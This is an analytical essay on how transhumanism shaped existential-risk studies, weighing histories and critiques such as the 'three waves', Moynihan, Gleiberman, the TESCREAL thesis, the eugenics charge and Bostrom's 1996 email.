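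He gives mostly ordinary reasons for acting. Nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage would kill so many people that preventing them is worthwhile whether or not they threaten the species. A civilisation that dealt with them would also have more resources, better institutions and more practice at cooperating if something worse came along. He mentions longtermism as one ethical framework among several. He also quotes the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI, in which many leading technologists called on governments and others to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories could agree on this without agreeing on why extinction would be bad.

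Some critics still object to the study of existential risk when it is separated from transhumanism. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the objection that concern for humanity as a whole can distract from catastrophes that particular peoples are already suffering. His review includes an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. A definition that counts only the end of the species would exclude these epidemics, even though many of those societies lost nearly everything.

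## 2020 to 2026: the dispute over what the transhumanist origin shows

Hardly anyone disputes that transhumanists wrote some of the founding papers of existential-risk studies, but historians and critics disagree about what this shows. Some see transhumanism as the field's first stage, which later researchers partly left behind. Others see it as a late addition to a discussion that began in the Enlightenment. The harshest critics think warnings about extinction help promote the technologies transhumanists want, and that the whole project descends from eugenics.

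### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres describe the field up to 2020 as three "waves", which differ in their definitions, values and methods:

| Wave | Starting point | Main values | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bostrom's 2002 paper | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Listing possible causes of disaster; the doomsday and simulation arguments |
| Second | The growth of effective altruism after 2009 | Doing as much good as possible, including for future people | Expected value; comparing causes by importance, neglect and tractability |
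| Third | Work on global systems from about 2014 | Several ethical views, often with more concern for people now alive | Studying how vulnerable and exposed societies are |

In their account, transhumanism explains why anyone needed a separate field. The first researchers hoped for a vast posthuman future, which seemed to require technologies that might kill everyone. They therefore had a reason to study how to develop those technologies safely, whereas Bill Joy, who did not share their hopes, could propose giving the technologies up.

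Second-wave researchers still wanted to maximise value but did not have to be transhumanists. A minority almost reversed the transhumanists' priorities by focusing on futures worse than extinction, such as an advanced civilisation that fills space with more suffering than happiness. Beard and Torres say Bostrom's theory would apparently count this as an okay outcome. That is doubtful, because his 2013 categories of existential risk include a mature civilisation that is dismally and irreparably flawed.

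The third wave includes people who reject the aim of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosophy researcher, distinguishes "Going Extinct" from "Being Extinct". She thinks extinction would be terrible because of the harm to people living through it, not because of the value missing afterwards. On her view, a war that killed 99% of humanity would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone, whereas Parfit thought killing everyone would be much worse.

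Beard and Torres do not present the waves as separate groups of people. Many researchers have moved between them without noticing much change in their own views, and the later waves have not replaced the earlier ones. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the scheme hard to test. The first wave's link to transhumanism also depends largely on starting in 2002. A historian who began with Leslie's general survey of 1996 would find a first wave that owed little to transhumanism.

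In "Ripples on the Great Sea of Life" (2020), SJ Beard and Émile Torres draw a modest conclusion from this history. They think most people will find the field absurd if its purpose is to explore the posthuman realm and create 10⁴⁶ future people. They also argue that the first wave's narrow values limited which risks it studied and who would work with it, "while not necessarily undermining the truth of its claims". Torres later became a much harsher critic of the field.

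### Moynihan's longer history

In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, presents today's research as continuing a project more than two centuries old. His book *X-Risk* appeared the same year.

Moynihan argues that for most of Western history people could not have regarded extinction as a great loss, because they thought nothing of value could permanently disappear. According to Hear This Idea, Aristotle believed that people had perfected and lost the arts and sciences infinitely many times, so whatever perished would return. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the other visible planets had inhabitants, and if minds like ours exist everywhere, humanity's end would be only a local loss.

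People had to abandon these beliefs before they could think that everything of value might depend on one species. Fossils showed that species die out for good. Later, astronomers searched for other civilisations and heard nothing. Evolutionary biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould argued that if humans vanished, nothing guaranteed that another intelligent species would take their place. None of this work depended on a wish to become posthuman.

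Hear This Idea's timeline, taken largely from Moynihan's book, has seventeen entries, and the transhumanist movement's two contributions come near the end. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* is the fifteenth entry, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk is the sixteenth, dated 2003, a year after he published it.

But the longer history does not separate the fear of extinction from hopes of transforming humanity. Moynihan thinks people realized at the same time that humanity might end early and that it might have a far greater future. His account includes the Russian cosmists of the 1890s, who wanted to use technology to revive the dead, achieve immortality and settle space. Even Parfit, late in his life, wrote that "future humans, or supra-humans" might achieve goods we cannot imagine. So hopes much like those of transhumanists were part of the discussion long before Max More gave transhumanism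 its modern definition.

The two histories are compatible because Moynihan explains where an idea came from, while Beard and Torres explain how a research field formed. They differ more in purpose. Moynihan objects to historians who use the past to "delegitimise our current normative standpoints", and wants to show that people have made real progress in understanding their situation. His history does show that worry about extinction is not a passing fashion. But an idea's origins can neither refute nor prove it, and Kant's ideas about planets do not help anyone estimate the risk from engineered diseases.

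Harper (2021) argues in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, that ideas about extinction and how to prevent it have a dark past. Defenders of the field may prefer to leave that part out of its long history.

### Warnings as a way of promoting technology

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gave a more suspicious history in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper drawn from her larger study. She calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that transhumanists made their programme respectable by talking about safety while continuing to advocate the same technologies. She calls this method "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults in advance to protect it from attack.

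Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, who later co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He thought this would win them the public support they needed, so at least one prominent transhumanist saw concern for safety as good publicity.

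Gleiberman also examines Open Philanthropy's grants. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in the name of safety, and OpenAI's later products started an industry-wide race to build larger models. The foundation also gave more than $8 million for research on reversing ageing, an old transhumanist cause, and helped fund the work of Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who co-founded a company making robots that replace warehouse workers.

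These grants show that money meant for safety can speed up a technology, but not that the donors intended this, and Gleiberman allows that some of the harm may have been inadvertent. The dates also count against the claim that the idea began as inoculation. Bostrom presented his theory in April 2001, before Hughes gave his advice, to an audience that already wanted the technologies and needed no reassurance. In the published paper he defined three of his four kinds of disaster by what happens to posthumanity, so it is unlikely that he was trying to hide a transhumanist programme.

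The theory of inoculation is also too easy to confirm. If both praise for a technology and warnings about it promote it, nothing anyone says can count against the theory. A better test is what people want governments to do. Gleiberman's description fits somebody who warns about AI and then asks for money to build it, but not Yudkowsky, who now wants an international treaty against superintelligence, enforced by bombing if necessary.

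She makes a stronger point about inevitability. Bostrom has said that superintelligent AI will arrive unless some cataclysm destroys us first, so people should concentrate on making it safe. Yet he also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. If humanity could fail to develop such technology, perhaps it could also decide not to. Bostrom can answer that lasting restraint is possible but very unlikely. He needs evidence for that political claim, because treating AI as inevitable makes a ban look pointless before anyone has examined the option.

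Gleiberman also accuses Bostrom of turning remote possibilities into urgent public concerns. She quotes his 2003 statement that nobody had grounds for dismissing the possibility of superhuman machines within fifty years. This is a poor example, because less than half of the fifty years have passed and several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build such machines.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a related complaint in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). In a passage Gleiberman quotes, they say Bostrom is "more interested in smoothing the way toward a future superintelligent existence" than in the risks of living as a vulnerable human being now. This fairly describes *Transhumanist Values*, where he valued safety as a means to the posthuman future, but it is much less fair to his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which counts only the lives of people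 who already exist.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known version of the criticism uses the acronym "TESCREAL", which Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians hope to bring about a Singularity, and the rationalists are a community around Yudkowsky who try to improve their reasoning. Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics when the two coined the term, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, for a time described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

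Gebru and Torres set out their argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they concluded that the values behind much of this effort come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

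*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's reasons for treating the seven movements together. The movements share origins and many current members, and they promise paradise while warning of doom. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout the movements, and note that sympathetic billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

Gebru and Torres then argue that AGI is unsafe by design. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a list of what it should and should not do, but nobody can write such a list for a system that is supposed to do everything. They also argue that warnings about extinction let companies call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for harm that is already happening, such as exploiting workers and damaging the environment. They recommend building systems with limited, well-defined purposes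 instead.

The argument about testing doesn't depend on the history. An engineer who has never heard of eugenics can agree that a machine with no defined purpose is hard to certify as safe, and so can someone who fears that AGI will kill everyone. Gebru and Torres therefore have more in common with some of the people they criticise than the acronym TESCREAL suggests.

The claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI needs more support. Globaia, an organisation that produces educational material, stresses in its summary of the paper that many people working on AI do not hold these views or realise how close they are to them. Those people must have another motive, and money is an obvious candidate. A company that expects to profit from replacing expensive workers has a reason to build AGI whatever its founders think about posthumans. Showing that ideology matters more would require comparing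 the behaviour of companies with and without it.

### The evidence about eugenics

Eugenics began with Francis Galton's work in the nineteenth century. He and his followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children, and eugenicists also tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. Gebru and Torres identify a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to change human traits within a generation. Its supporters say that letting parents choose has nothing to do with the earlier coercion, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

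Transhumanism does partly descend from eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. But the later movement took its modern definition from Max More, and a shared name is weak evidence of a shared doctrine. Højme (2019), who is otherwise very critical of Bostrom in *Whose Survival?*, observes that Bostrom emphasised individual liberty and treated the Holocaust as a consequence of eugenics. Bostrom's insistence that people be free to refuse enhancement distinguishes him from those who sterilised people by force, but not from anyone who hopes parents will freely choose cleverer children.

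Gebru and Torres also cite the passage on "dysgenic" pressures in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He imagined that if more intelligent people kept having fewer children, humanity might eventually lack the talent to sustain an advanced civilisation. He then gave reasons not to expect this:

- Average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century, although he noted that nobody was sure this reflected real gains in important abilities.
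- Parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life.
- Human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant first.

Quoting the passage without these qualifications makes Bostrom appear to warn about a danger he dismissed. Still, he included an old eugenic fear on his list, and he dismissed it partly because parents would be able to select their children's genes, which will not reassure readers who object to genetic selection.

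Bostrom's 1996 email is much stronger evidence of prejudice. During a discussion on the Extropians list about stating controversial opinions bluntly, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur to explain how others would hear the remark. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology.

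Bostrom repudiated the email and said it did not represent his views, then or now. This is hard to reconcile with his statement at the time that he believed the claim. He also denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term. But he did not say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between racial groups, leaving that question to people with more relevant knowledge, and many critics thought this spoiled the apology. Later that month Truthdig published an article by Torres that linked Bostrom and longtermism to the "eternal return of eugenics".

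Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere.

The email shows that one of the field's founders expressed a racist belief among people who would soon help to shape his ideas. That is a good reason to look carefully at any part of his work that depends on his opinion of which people or traits are valuable. But the arguments themselves contain no premise about race, and his calculation of how long a delay is worthwhile gives the same answer whoever performs it.

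Gebru and Torres claim more broadly that such attitudes are pervasive in all these movements. They cite offensive statements by prominent members, the frequent discussion of IQ, and some members' support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. This evidence establishes what particular people said, but showing that the attitudes are pervasive would require a survey of members, preferably with a comparison group such as other programmers or academics.

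They also argue that these attitudes lead to AI systems that harm marginalised groups. But engineers train these systems on enormous collections of human writing and images, which already contain plenty of prejudice. A team with no connection to transhumanism would probably build a biased system from the same material unless it worked to prevent it.

### Disagreements inside the bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will probably kill everyone unless people stop building it, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares the two to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared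 belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

People can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology. An effective altruist may believe that AI is dangerous without wanting enhancement or space settlement, and Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting them all. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

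Grouping the movements together also makes it harder to predict what their members will recommend. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism leads some people to criticise the rush towards AGI because of existential risk, and others to regard AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future. Transhumanists had been arguing about this since at least 2000, when Max More answered Bill Joy.

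Critics who overlook these differences can misread the arguments. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Andreessen's demand for speed as a longtermist obligation, but his argument has little to do with the distant future. He wants to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and someone who cares only about people now alive could make the same argument. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's case for haste in 2001.

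Torres mainly worries that longtermists will sacrifice living people for imaginary ones. Brennan replies that nobody reshapes their life around a one-in-a-billion risk from AI. The people who worry about AI mostly expect a catastrophe within decades that would kill them or their children. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

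This is right when the risk is high, but another of Brennan's examples shows that philosophy matters when the risk is low. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says this might lead most people to give climate change slightly more priority, whereas a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both groups use the same estimate, so only their values can explain the difference.

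### Torres in 2009

Torres was once part of these movements. In *Rational Capitulationism*, an article published under the name Phil Torres, Torres (2009) credited transhumanists with most of the growing literature on existential risk and tentatively endorsed transhumanism. Torres later worked as a longtermist philosopher before deciding that the ideology was deeply harmful.

Torres was already pessimistic about technology in the 2009 article, rejecting the idea that technological progress reliably makes people better off. Torres argued that most problems technology solves were caused or made possible by earlier technology. For example, people now invent filters to remove pollutants from drinking water, but their distant ancestors had clean water without them.

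Torres also noted that the number of ways civilisation might end had grown from about one before the Second World War to about 23 on Bostrom's list. If this continued, there might be an "existential risk singularity" that made self-destruction virtually certain. The comparison is misleading because Bostrom's list includes asteroid impacts, which were just as possible before the war, and the list may only be longer because people have spent more time identifying risks.

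Torres nevertheless supported transhumanism, because giving up a whole field of technology seemed "entirely implausible". By the 2020s Torres was calling for humanity to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Much of Torres's pessimism had therefore been there from the start, and one of the largest changes was in what Torres thought people could realistically do about it. Brennan objects that people still need new inventions, such as clean cookstoves that families in poor countries would want to use. Brennan also points out that Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, which would probably require the threat of force. Torres is fairly close to Yudkowsky on this policy.

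### When an origin counts as evidence

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. If an idea's origin could refute it, defenders of the field could dismiss Torres's criticism as the work of a former transhumanist, which would be equally unreasonable. When an argument states all its premises, anyone can check it without knowing who belonged to the Extropians list. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, tests the leading arguments for existential risk from AI. It points out that if they fail, longtermists lose much of their reason for putting AI ahead of poverty, global health and climate change.

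The origin of an idea matters more when people are asked to trust someone's judgement. Bostrom gave no calculation for his 25% estimate of existential disaster, so a reader who accepts it is relying on his judgement. That reader can reasonably ask whether Bostrom would have made the same estimate even if it were wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain technology is very dangerous, and asks a member of a community that has worried about it for years. The member would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it is not, so the member's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 53%. An outsider would call it dangerous 60% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it is not, so the outsider's warning should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

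Even five insiders who reached their opinions independently would raise it only to 64%, and people who have read the same papers and debated on the same forums are not independent. This is a reason to give the community's agreement less weight, but not to conclude that the community is wrong. If an insider explains the danger in enough detail for outsiders to check, the outsiders can ignore who gave the explanation.

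### Problems, definitions and people consulted

A field's founders also influence which questions its researchers ask. Those researchers might estimate every risk they study accurately but neglect an important danger because it does not interest them. Beard and Torres think this happened in the first wave, when researchers concentrated on a few technological risks and paid little attention to who might use the technologies to destroy the world. Leslie had considered "risks from philosophy", such as the belief that only reducing suffering matters, which might lead someone to think that ending all life would be a kindness.

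Beard and Torres overstate the contrast, since Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on his list of sudden disasters. But he said much less about why anyone would want to misuse it. Torres took up that question in 2017 and sorted the possible culprits into groups such as apocalyptic terrorists and people with moral reasons for wanting everyone dead.

Kuhlemann gives a more general explanation. She thinks researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and involve impressive technology. They neglect "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion, overfishing and shortages of fresh water, which develop slowly and result from ordinary behaviour. A taste for technology would explain this pattern, but so would the belief that a lack of fresh water is much less likely than an engineered disease to kill everybody. The pattern alone therefore does not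 prove bias. Proving it would require comparing the attention each risk receives with the best available estimate of its danger.

A definition can still reflect its authors' values after people have forgotten where it came from. Højme asks what values could be common to all the future beings that the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" might cover, some of whom may be unlike anything we can imagine. Bostrom later suggested that a superintelligence could help work out what we ought to value, with people reviewing its answer. Højme replies that the reviewers would bring back the same disagreements about values that the superintelligence was supposed to settle.

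Højme also thinks the concept leaves out people's actual lives, but exaggerates the reasoning behind it by saying that it requires extinction to be "infinitely worse" than losing nearly everyone. Parfit and Bostrom needed only a very large difference. A finite loss, unlike an infinite one, does not automatically outweigh the interests of people alive today.

The narrow membership of the early field matters most when researchers recommend policies. Gleiberman describes effective altruists as overwhelmingly white men from privileged backgrounds, and argues that they treat their own preferred future as humanity's natural goal. Cremer and Kemp propose citizens' assemblies as one remedy for this narrowness. Estimating how likely an engineered virus is to escape from a laboratory requires expert knowledge, so a more varied group would not necessarily do it better. But deciding whether to accept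 a 1% risk of killing everyone in return for a cure for ageing also requires a judgement about the value of longer lives, and transhumanists have no special expertise in that.
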